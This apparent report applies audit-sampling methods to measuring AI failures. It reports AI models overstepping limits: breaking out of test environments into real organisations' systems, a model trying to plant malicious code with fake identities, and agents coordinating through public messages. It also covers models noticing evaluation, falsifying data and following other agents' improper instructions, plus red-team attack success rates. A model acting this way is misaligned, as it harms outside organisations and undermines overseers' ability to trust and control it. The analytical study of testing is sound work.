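The estimate also works for one class of items. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses it in a search for "interesting" items, dividing the number of interesting items seen exactly once by the sample size. This report proposes extending it to audits, with errors as the interesting items. This is not an established audit method, and neither ISA 530 nor AS 2315 mentions it.

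Suppose a sample of 100 invoices contains four errors and each is of a different kind. The estimated chance that the next invoice has an error of yet another kind is 4/100, or 4 percent. That equals the failure rate that the auditor would have projected without isolating anything. The total stays the same however the auditor sorts the four errors:

| How the auditor sorts the four errors | Kinds seen once | Estimated rate for kinds not yet seen | Rate for kinds already seen | Total |
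|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of one kind | 0 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Three alike and one odd | 1 | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| All different | 4 | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The middle row shows the urn. The Good–Turing estimate is that 1 percent of its objects, about 100, have shapes not yet drawn. Isolating the cube lowered the error estimate by 96, so an auditor who isolates it leaves out almost exactly the errors expected from those shapes.

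Proving that an error won't recur doesn't make it sound to leave that error out of the projection. If 400 of 10,000 invoices each have an error caused by a separate one-time mishap, a sample of 100 will contain about four of these errors. The auditor could prove that none of the four affects any other invoice, but about 396 of the 9,900 invoices outside the sample would still have errors, the same 4 percent rate as in the sample.

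The same reasoning applies to the chatbot that failed in two of 300 conversations. If its developer argues that the failures have nothing in common, the estimated chance that the next conversation fails in some new way is 0.67 percent. At that rate, the log would contain about 6,700 other failures that the developer's explanations of these two do not cover.

The estimate is rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61 divided by the sample size. For 100 items, that is a typical error of about eight percentage points, twice the estimate. The estimate should be closer when errors are rare, as in most audits, but even then four errors in 100 items are consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 10 percent. It is also slightly too high on average, because it describes a sample with one fewer item.

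A larger sample doesn't always solve the problem. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method can estimate the share of unseen kinds consistently for every possible population, so an auditor has to assume something about how common the different kinds are. An auditor shouldn't report 4 percent as a precise measure of unseen errors, but the estimate is good enough to reject zero, the share implied by leaving out all four errors.

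### What auditors do with odd errors

Auditors often isolate errors in practice. Burgstahler and Jiambalvo reported that a large majority of auditors favoured isolating errors that appeared to be unique. The two researchers suspected that errors seemed unique because of details such as who made them and why.

Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (1994), in *The Effect of Containment Information and Error Frequency*, tested this by separately varying how common an error seemed and the evidence on whether it was contained, meaning limited to a well-defined part of the items outside the sample. Containment evidence strongly affected whether auditors projected the error, regardless of how common it seemed, although frequency also mattered. Auditors were therefore considering where else the error could occur, not just reacting to a sense that it was odd. That is a better question to consider, but in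 the Dutch model even answering it correctly doesn't protect the auditor.

In Hermanson's *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions* (1997), 141 auditors from five of the six largest accounting firms of the time each judged six errors. Auditors were more likely to project an error if they had more experience of the task or worked for a firm with a more structured audit method. Control risk, the risk that a company's own checks fail to prevent or catch errors, made no difference. That is surprising, because weak checks let through unusual errors as well as common ones, which gives auditors more reason to expect others.

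Reisch, McKenzie and Friedberg (2003), in *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors*, gave four cases to 78 US state auditors. The auditors projected systematic errors more often than non-systematic ones, and it generally made no difference whether the errors were intentional. However, the Good–Turing estimate for unseen errors is highest when the mistakes in a sample have nothing in common. The auditors' preference may be explained by how obviously a systematic error, such as a faulty price list, affects many invoices.

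These experiments used written cases, and auditors might behave differently in a real audit. Elder and Allen (1998), in *An empirical investigation of the auditor's decision to project errors*, therefore examined errors in inventory and in amounts owed by customers in the audit files of three large firms. American standards required auditors to project these errors, but they often did not. Their most common explanation was that the error was too small to matter. But in a sample of 1 percent of the items, an error of €400 projects to €40,000.

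Elder and Allen suggest that auditors used containment to resolve large errors, whose exclusion changes the result most. They also found that the auditors did not explicitly consider sampling risk when projecting errors, so they may have compared a best estimate with the limit and left no margin for an unrepresentative sample. The professional standards of the time called for auditors to consider the qualitative aspects of an error but did not address whether containment was appropriate.

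Practice seems to have improved since, though the evidence comes from a single large firm. In *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, Durney, Elder and Glover (2014) studied 160 uses of sampling at the firm after the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for company accounts and created the PCAOB. Errors were smaller and less frequent than in earlier research, samples were larger, and auditors evaluated errors better. Durney and colleagues conclude that earlier criticisms of audit sampling may not be a serious concern in most cases. Lower error rates mean that auditors face the question of isolation less often, but isolation is no safer in the few accounts that contain too many errors.

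Firms' policies still differed a year later. In *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed the sampling experts at the head offices of six international firms. All six said their firms generally require auditors to project errors. One firm prohibited treating any error as an anomaly. An expert at another said auditors isolated errors in less than half of the cases in which they sampled amounts, and could do so without consulting anyone outside the audit team. "Less than half" could be far more often than the "extremely rare circumstances" of ISA 530, although it is an expert's impression and not a count.

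The experts also described auditors who did not understand the calculation. Some teams left out small errors without realising that the projected amount plus sampling risk could be material, and one expert said that most auditors "cannot manually recalculate the projection". Christensen and colleagues suggest templates and more training. An auditor who doesn't know why a €400 error became €40,000 is likely to find the projection unreasonable and look for a reason to isolate the error.

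In *Sample size and error containment judgments in non-statistical audit sampling*, Baumeister (2019) ran experiments on the first planned revision of Germany's sampling standards in thirty years. The results suggest that the stricter wording could make auditors more wary of arbitrarily treating errors as isolated and lead them to take larger samples.

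## Tracing an AI failure to a cause and confining it

To call an error an anomaly, an auditor needs a high degree of certainty that it affects nothing else. Without that certainty, the auditor may still have evidence that the error can occur only in a defined part of the population, and can confine it by examining that part in full. If several errors share a feature, paragraph A17 of ISA 530, in IAASA's edition, lets the auditor identify every item in the population with that feature and test those items too.

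A17 has no rule on whether the confined errors are then excluded from the projection. In the Dutch model, auditors who relied on the original sample to clear the other strata often approved bad accounts, so any procedure for confining errors needs a new sample from outside the affected part of the population.

### Six steps for an AI system

ISA 530 was not written for AI systems, but a tester can base a procedure on its paragraph A17. Suppose the chatbot failed in two of 300 conversations sampled at random from a log of a million, and its search tool had returned an outdated refund policy both times.

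1. **State the cause in a form that someone else can check.** "The chatbot gets confused about refunds" would fit almost any failure. The tester can check whether the old document is to blame by re-running the failed questions with the old policy and with the new one. If a question fails in 12 of 20 runs with the old policy and in none with the new one, the document plays a part. Twenty clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent, however.
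2. **Predict which other runs the cause affects.** Here, these are the conversations in which the tool returned the old policy. The tester should write this down before looking at more results.
3. **List all of those runs.** Suppose the tool's records show 12,000 of them.
4. **Test every run on the list.** The tester finds wrong promises in 5,400 conversations. In the other 6,600, the old and new policies happened to give the same answer.
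5. **Draw a new random sample from outside the list.** This sample comes from the remaining 988,000 conversations.
6. **Report the confined failures as a separate count.** The report gives 5,400 failures from the outdated policy, then a failure rate and an upper bound for everything else.

The tester can quickly check the list against the original sample. If the list has 12,000 conversations, the sample of 300 should include three or four of them. If the list had only 400, the chance of drawing two or more would be less than 1 percent, so a tester who found two or more in the sample should suspect that the list is too short or the cause is wrong.

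The fifth step can require a large sample. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate outside the list is below 0.1 percent, the tester needs about 3,000 random conversations without a failure. In this example, that bound allows at most about 990 failures outside the list. Together with the 5,400 on it, they would make up 0.64 percent of the log, so the chatbot would meet its limit of 1 percent. But if the true rate outside the list were 0.05 percent, a sample of 3,000 would contain at least one failure 78 percent of the time.

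The whole procedure takes 15,000 reviews. If the retailer only wants to know whether the chatbot meets its limit, it would do better to review 3,000 random conversations from the full log, which would answer that question about 85 percent of the time. Confining the failure is worth the extra work if software can check the list, or if the retailer wants to find the 5,400 customers and correct the errors.

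A failure outside the list means that the stated cause does not explain every failure. The tester may find a second cause, make a second list and sample again, but each round gives a bad system another chance to pass. The risk of wrongly concluding that the rate outside the lists is below 0.1 percent can reach 14 percent with three rounds, compared with 5 percent with one. A tester who expects several rounds should use larger samples from the start.

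### Where a cause can lie

Whether these steps work depends largely on whether some record separates the runs that share the cause from those that don't.

| Location of the cause | Runs that share it | Record that can list them | Way to check the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving infrastructure, the machines and software that run the model | Runs on the faulty servers or code | Routing and deployment logs | Repeat the request on a healthy server |
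| System prompt | Runs with that version of the instructions | Dated versions of the prompt | Repeat the run without the suspect line |
| Test environment | Runs in that environment | Test logs and network settings | Repeat the test in a corrected environment |
| Model weights | Every run of the model | None | Compare with another model, or retrain |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute every answer. A faulty server affects only the requests it handles, but every request uses the weights. If the weights cause a failure, every run in the population shares that cause, including runs in other companies' products built on the same model.

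The tester can try to confine a failure by describing the inputs that trigger it, such as questions about gift cards bought abroad. But no one can yet determine from a model's weights exactly which inputs those are. The tester has to guess from the failures already found, and a slightly different question may fall outside the description and still trigger the failure. Without a reliable list of the affected inputs, the tester has to project the failure like any other.

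Developers therefore have a reason to prefer other explanations. A fault in a server or a prompt has a start and an end, and engineers can often fix it in an hour. The causes also combine, because a bad instruction does harm only if the model responds badly to it.

### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the cause was three infrastructure faults that overlapped in time.

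| Fault | Period | Models affected | Chance of a complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From August 5, with a fix from September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Good, from routing records |
| Servers produced corrupted text | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Partial, by searching for odd characters |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | From late August, with reversals on September 4 and 12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Poor |

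Anthropic reported the share of affected requests only for the first fault. That fault initially misdirected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change to how servers shared the load, the figure reached 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. The share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic must have been able to count the misdirected requests to calculate such small shares, so it could probably have listed them.

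These figures count misdirected requests, some of which may still have received a good reply, so the share is an upper limit on the failures from this cause. The share also depends on whether it is measured by requests or by users. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

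The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, which a simple search would find. It also produced syntax errors in code, which are harder to tell from the model's ordinary mistakes.

The third fault left no such trace. It appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, and it changed with unrelated factors such as whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed once and then fail. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and received user reports that fitted it on Opus 3. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. The list of affected models was incomplete, so it was sensible to treat every model the change might have touched as exposed.

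In late August, someone who blamed only the misdirected requests could have listed them all correctly and still found failures elsewhere, because the other two faults were also active. Testing a sample of requests from outside the list guards against this mistake.

Anthropic's routine tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the tests were noisy. A rough calculation shows how hard the first fault would have been to detect. Suppose a model fails 20 percent of test questions normally and 40 percent on the wrong servers. If 0.8 percent of requests are misdirected, its overall failure rate is only 20.16 percent, and a test needs about 250,000 questions for that increase to equal two standard errors. If 16 percent are misdirected, about 625 questions are enough.

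Even if the list is complete, testing everything on it may not be possible. Anthropic's privacy controls limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not reported, which made it harder to find and reproduce the faults. A company in that position could have software check the listed conversations without showing them to engineers, or count them all as failures.

### Competing explanations for Grok's posts

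In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. According to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), xAI apologized and blamed a software update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours.

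There were other explanations at the time, and each leads to a different list:

| Explanation | Replies that the tester would have to list |
|---|---|
| xAI: a code update restored old instructions | All of Grok's replies on X during the 16 hours |
| A change to Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend | All replies from that weekend until xAI changed the instructions again |
| Musk: Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Replies to provocative users, whatever the date |
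| Grok's training | All replies |

The second and fourth come from Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The published instructions had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Czopek described four incidents of false or offensive posts and concluded that the model's training, instructions and the material it drew on had probably all contributed. If any of the four incidents fell outside the 16 hours, xAI's update can't explain it.

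xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that Wccftech quoted. The company could have supported this by giving the same posts and the old instructions to other models. If they produced similar replies, the instructions would be enough to explain the failure. If only Grok praised Hitler, its weights would be part of the cause, and other instructions might bring out the same behaviour. Running Grok without the old instructions would show only that they were a trigger.

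Sampling replies from the days before July 7 would have taken even less work. Offensive posts in that sample would have shown that the update was not the only cause. xAI also removed the old code, restructured the whole system and published a new system prompt. Because it made so many changes at once, nobody can tell from better behaviour afterwards which of them mattered.

### Searching 141,006 test runs

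In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests.

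The search started with a list of the runs that a possible cause could have affected, as in the third step. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gained internet access. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) also describes a search for evidence that models could reach the internet from inside test environments. According to Anthropic's post, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the review found three incidents in six runs, and four of those runs affected the same organisation. Six runs is about one in every 23,500 reviewed.

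Anthropic searched the whole list, so this figure has no sampling error, but the search may have missed something. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the review began on July 23 and had found all three incidents by July 24. Two days is too short for people to read 141,006 transcripts, so software probably did most of the reading, and it can overlook a breach that looks like normal activity.

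A random check of the remaining transcripts would be weak evidence about such rare events. If people read 3,000 of them and found no breach, up to 0.1 percent could contain one, which is about 140 runs, or more than 20 times the number found. If the search had missed six runs, people would have to read about 55,000 transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. It would be more efficient to hide copies of known breaches, with the details changed, among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

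The list could also be incomplete. OpenAI's models had escaped through a vulnerability nobody knew about, so a list based on known internet access would have left out their runs. Anthropic would need to check some runs from environments it believed were sealed.

The three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Mexico Business News reports that Claude mistook the real systems it encountered for part of the exercise. The test environment made the breaches possible, but the fact that different models made the same mistake suggests that part of the cause is how Anthropic trains them. Sealing the environments protects outside organisations during tests, but Claude could still make the same mistake if a customer asks it to test the security of the customer's own network with an open internet connection.

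### How EU auditors count confined errors

Auditors of European Union spending have written rules for combining confined errors with projected ones. National audit authorities test samples of EU-funded projects and report an error rate to the European Commission. The limit for this rate is 2 percent. Guidance from the European Commission (2018) for the 2014–2020 funds divides the errors in a sample into three main classes.

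Systemic errors also affect spending outside the sample, in well-defined and similar circumstances, and usually result from a weak control. If the authorities have identified every affected project and the exact amount, they add that amount to the total without projecting it. If they have traced only part of the error by the time they report, they project it as a random error. Auditors add anomalous errors, defined as in ISA 530, to the total at their own value, or leave them out if the country corrected them before the report. All other errors are random, and auditors project them.

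The total error rate is the sum of these amounts divided by the spending in the population. Suppose an authority samples €10 million of €100 million in spending and finds €250,000 of errors, of which €100,000 are plainly random. The result depends on how it classifies the other €150,000:

| Classification of the €150,000 | Amount added to the total | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | €1.5 million | 2.5% |
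| Systemic, fully traced, with €600,000 found in all | €600,000 | about 1.6% |
| Systemic, only partly traced | €1.5 million | 2.5% |
| Anomalous, not corrected | €150,000 | about 1.15% |
| Anomalous, corrected | €0 | about 1.0% |

Tracing the error in full brings the rate under the limit in this case, but it could raise the rate if the authorities found €2 million of errors instead of €600,000. The rule for partly traced errors is the most useful one for AI testing. Under it, a developer who has a plausible cause but no complete list of errors would have to project the failure until the list was finished.

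The guidance also covers errors that auditors find by following up a sampled error within the same project. If a sampled invoice belongs to an illegal contract, for example, other invoices under that contract are probably irregular too. The auditor projects the sampled error but does not add the others, because following one contract doesn't show whether other projects have the same problem. Similarly, a tester who reads all of one customer's conversations after a failure learns about that customer but not how far the failure extends.

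For the current funds, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1060* (2021) requires the same sum of projected random errors, fully traced systemic errors and uncorrected anomalies.

### Whether a fixed failure can leave the count

The EU also reports a second figure, the residual error rate, which takes corrections into account. In one of the Commission's examples, a total error rate of 2.2 percent falls to a residual rate of 1.99 percent once the country corrects the errors in the sample. Correcting a systemic error likewise lowers the residual rate but leaves the total error rate unchanged. An AI developer could similarly publish both the failure rate of the system as tested and the rate after the fix.

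The Commission also allows an authority to leave out an error that officials had already found and begun to correct before the auditors drew the sample. The officials need documents to prove this, and the correction must reach the accounts. An equivalent rule for AI would leave out a bug that engineers were already fixing when the tester chose the conversations, but not one they learned about from the test.

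A software fix may not work, and its effect on the failure rate is unknown, whereas correcting an account changes it by a known amount of money. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem after one of them took part in discussions about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The requirement was 99 percent confidence that the software would fail in fewer than 0.1 percent of emergencies, which takes 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. After any failure, the engineers had to fix the fault.

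One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. It seemed cautious, because it ignored all the successes before the failure. Littlewood and Wright pointed out that it ignored the failure as well, and that any software will eventually pass if engineers can repeat the test without limit. They instead kept every failure in the count, as if nobody had fixed anything:

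| Failures so far | Total tests needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% | Total tests needed for a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the rule in the middle column, software that fails on the 1,000th test needs 5,635 more without a failure, which is more than the original 4,602. If it fails on the last of the 4,602 tests, it needs only 2,033 more. Under the rule in the last column, the next run of tests is always longer than the previous one, wherever the failure occurred. Littlewood and Wright preferred that rule for safety-critical systems because users care about how the system will perform, which a bound on the failure rate doesn't directly describe.

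They gave no credit for fixes because some faults in a program can cause failures several orders of magnitude more often than others, so removing one fault may make almost no difference. For the chatbot with two failures in 300 conversations, the rule in the middle column would still require 330 more clean conversations after a repair, while starting again would take only 300.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledged that even their rules are not cautious enough, because a fix can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. Something like this happened with Anthropic's compiler bug. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for an error that sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then began to affect users.

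Littlewood and Wright refused to give credit for a fix without hard evidence of its effect, and confining the cause well can provide some. If the retailer deletes the outdated refund policy, the 3,000 clean conversations still count as evidence, because the 988,000 conversations outside the list never involved that document and deleting it would not have changed them. The tester can replay the 12,000 listed conversations with the new policy to test the fix. If engineers instead retrain the model to ignore outdated documents, they change the weights behind every answer. The 3,000 clean conversations then describe a model that the retailer no longer uses, so the tester has to draw a new sample.

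## Why failures found by targeted search give no rate

Many AI failures are found by people looking for them. A red team might spend a week trying to make the retailer's chatbot offer refunds it shouldn't, then report that 8 percent of its attempts worked. That figure could be mistaken for a failure rate from a random sample, but the team chose its attempts to cause failures. Auditors also search for errors, and their standards don't let them project the errors they find this way.

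### The rule on specific items

Under the application material of ISA 500, results from items the auditor has picked out "cannot be projected to the entire population". The quotation is from *Selecting the items for audit testing* (2023), a blog post that repeats the standard's wording.

Ang (2013), in *Audit Sampling*, gives the example of an auditor who tests sales of more than S$10,000, and adds that such results "do not provide audit evidence concerning the remainder of the population". Suppose the auditor finds errors in four of 50 large sales. The small sales are probably worse if a manager reviews only the large ones, but probably better if only the large ones involve complicated discounts. The four errors are consistent with either case, so they don't show whether the small sales are better or worse.

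### Why projection needs the chance of selection

When a tester draws 500 conversations at random from a log of a million, each one represents 2,000, so 40 failures project to 80,000. A prompt that a red teamer writes because it looks likely to cause a failure may resemble thousands of real conversations or none, and nobody knows how likely the red teamer was to think of it. Without known selection probabilities, the same findings are consistent with almost any failure rate in ordinary use.

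Suppose a red team attacks a chatbot 500 times, each time posing as a customer who claims that a manager has already approved the refund. The chatbot makes an excluded offer 40 times. In ordinary use, one conversation in 1,000 includes such a claim. The following three chatbots would all be expected to fail 40 of the 500 attempts:

| Chatbot | Failure rate when the customer claims approval | Failure rate in all other conversations | Failure rate in ordinary use | Failures expected in a random sample of 500 |
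|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 0% | 0.008% | 0.04 |
| B | 8% | 3% | 3.0% | 15 |
| C | 8% | 12% | 12.0% | 60 |

Chatbot C fails about 1,500 times as often as chatbot A in ordinary use. The red team can't tell them apart because it never holds the kind of conversation in which they differ. Making 50,000 attempts instead of 500 would give a more precise estimate of the 8 percent but still wouldn't distinguish the three chatbots. A random sample of 500 conversations would easily distinguish them.

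The 8 percent also depends on how the red team spends its time, even when the chatbot stays the same. Suppose the team tries 460 ideas that don't work, then finds one that always makes the chatbot fail and uses it 40 times. That is also 40 failures in 500 attempts. If the team had stopped at the first failure, it would have reported one in 461, or 0.2 percent. If it had used the trick another 500 times, it would have reported 54 percent.

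### What a find establishes

A single failure proves that the system can fail in that way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that people often use red teaming as a kind of "existence proof", to collect examples of bad behaviour and discover unforeseen problems without trying to measure how common they are.

A targeted search of real records also gives a minimum count. A tester who searches the March log for claims of a manager's approval and finds 40 bad offers knows that the log contains at least 40, so the failure rate is at least 0.004 percent. That minimum is correct, though far below chatbot C's true rate. Conversations that a red team makes up don't count toward the minimum, because no customer took part in them.

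The transcript of a failure shows how serious it was and often what led to it. If the chatbot promised a €1,500 refund after a false claim of approval, its owner can cap refunds the same day. The false claim is also a possible cause, so the owner can list other conversations that contain one.

Finding a failure is also a reason to reassess the risk and look further. After Claude models had gained access to real systems in four cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for similar cases. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is mild evidence that the scan works, since a scan that catches only half of such incidents would catch all four about 6 percent of the time. It may still be worse at catching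 incidents that don't resemble those four.

### What finding nothing establishes

If 500 random conversations contain no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6 percent. If none of 500 attacks succeeds, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by the same team. It gives no bound for other attacks or for ordinary conversations.

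An auditor who checks the 50 most suspicious invoices and finds nothing wrong can reasonably feel better about the rest. How much better depends on how good the auditor is at spotting bad invoices, and 50 clean results don't measure that.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much results depend on where testers look. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models worked on very hard hacking problems while a second copy of the answer sat in a nearby system outside the exercise. At its maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every such boundary in real use.

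The warning was justified. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in simulations of hard hacking tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as inserting harmful code into software that other people rely on. All of these targets were simulated too. The results of the two tests, with those of a third that started from real work, were as follows:

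| Test of GPT-6 Astra | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard hacking problems with a planted second answer | Attacking the system that held it | 0% |
| AISI simulation, with no mention of whether the internet was allowed | Attacking outside targets | 60 of 499 (12.0%) |
| AISI simulation, with instructions that more clearly ruled out the internet | Attacking outside targets | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
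| Replays of coding tasks by OpenAI's employees | Any action that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 34 of 54,218 (0.063%) |

The first three rows test much the same thing, whether Astra attacks systems it has no permission to attack, and the results range from never to one run in eight. Only the last row is based on work that people actually gave a model. It counts a different and broader kind of failure, and the work came from OpenAI's own staff, not its customers.

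AISI also reported that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how far this influenced Astra's actions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. But in 41 to 51 percent of samples from Apollo's tests, depending on how much it reasoned, Astra remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

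### The flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. For each task, the model receives a problem description and the existing code, and it passes if its changes pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these tasks that found serious flaws in at least 82 (59.4 percent).

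OpenAI selected the 138 tasks because its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 runs, so they were not a random sample. In 49 of them, the hidden tests required one particular implementation, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned, and rejected other correct solutions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. Seven more had other problems.

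Flaws like these make models fail, so searching failed tasks will find many more of them than a random draw would. Projecting the 59.4 percent to the whole benchmark would give 297 flawed tasks, but the audit shows only that at least 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent, are flawed. From the audit alone, the other 362 tasks could all be sound or all be flawed, so the true share could be anywhere from 16.4 to 88.8 percent.

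The way OpenAI chose the tasks narrows that range somewhat. If o3 consistently solved the other 362, their tests accepted its solutions, so few of those tests probably reject nearly every correct solution. Other flaws could still be common. A test that accepts wrong solutions makes a task look easy, so a search that starts from failures will miss it. Models can also pass a flawed test from memory. OpenAI reports that every advanced model it checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible.

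A minimum count of flawed tasks was enough for OpenAI to decide to stop using the benchmark, without a rate for the whole set. The best published score was 80.9 percent, which left about 95 tasks unsolved. At least 82 tasks had serious flaws and could account for many of those, so further gains in the score would mean little.

### Tests built to provoke misbehaviour

Some tests search for failures by creating situations where they are likely. To test whether models would follow improper instructions from other AI agents, OpenAI gave the models a browsing task with access to a simulated message board. Messages already on the board encouraged the models to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged in 27 percent and never followed them.

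OpenAI designed this test to elicit such behaviour and revised it repeatedly. If a version had elicited nothing, the designers would have had reason to write another. The 52 percent therefore comes from a version they settled on after a search, much like the trick that the red team found on its 461st attempt.

Even if 52 percent is right for that situation, the rate in ordinary use depends on how often agents come across such a board, which the test doesn't measure. If it happens in one browsing task out of 10,000, GPT-5.6 Sol would follow improper instructions in about 0.005 percent of tasks. If it happens in one out of 100, the figure would be about 0.5 percent.

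OpenAI gives similar warnings about several other tests. To test whether coding agents misreport their own work, it deliberately chose tasks that might elicit dishonesty, and it doesn't expect the results to match the rate in real use. To measure factual errors, it uses conversations that users have flagged as containing errors, and it says the results don't measure how often ChatGPT makes things up.

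### Ten of 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes testing that was less clearly a targeted search. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated computer networks to see whether they could break in. In 10 of these runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused.

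Ten of 122 is 8.2 percent. AISI was measuring hacking ability, not looking for misbehaviour, and it reviewed every run, so it didn't pick out the bad ones. But the 8.2 percent averages very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had run only Mythos 5, the overall figure would probably have been near 21 percent, and without Mythos 5 it would have been about 1 percent.

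The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without breaking the rules. AISI adds that in other runs agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

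The ten runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A standard margin of error for ten failures in 122 runs would therefore be too narrow.

The 122 runs are representative of further runs of the same two challenges by the same mix of models under the same settings. AISI is now tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, so it is unlikely to repeat those conditions. In its simulations with Astra, a clearer instruction about the internet cut the rate of attacks by a factor of 30, which suggests that the settings matter a lot.

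AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, only that it was "possible, sustained, and new". Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI had not expected the attacks, and discovering them led it to stop the tests, review all 122 runs and start checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

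### Whether attack success rates can rank models

Developers may accept that an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, isn't a failure rate for ordinary use but still use it to compare two models. If 8 percent of attacks succeed against one model and 27 percent against another, the first seems safer.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the measurements must be valid. Published comparisons often fail the first condition because the attackers had different numbers of tries. In one, a new attack succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 model, and an older attack on 31 percent. But the new attack generated 392 answers per request and kept the most promising one, while the older attack had a single try. A request with a 1 percent chance of success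 per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a model 160 harmful requests 50 times each, with high randomness and no special attack method. At least one try succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. The best of 17 published attack methods had reached 88 percent on the same model, with a somewhat different judge.

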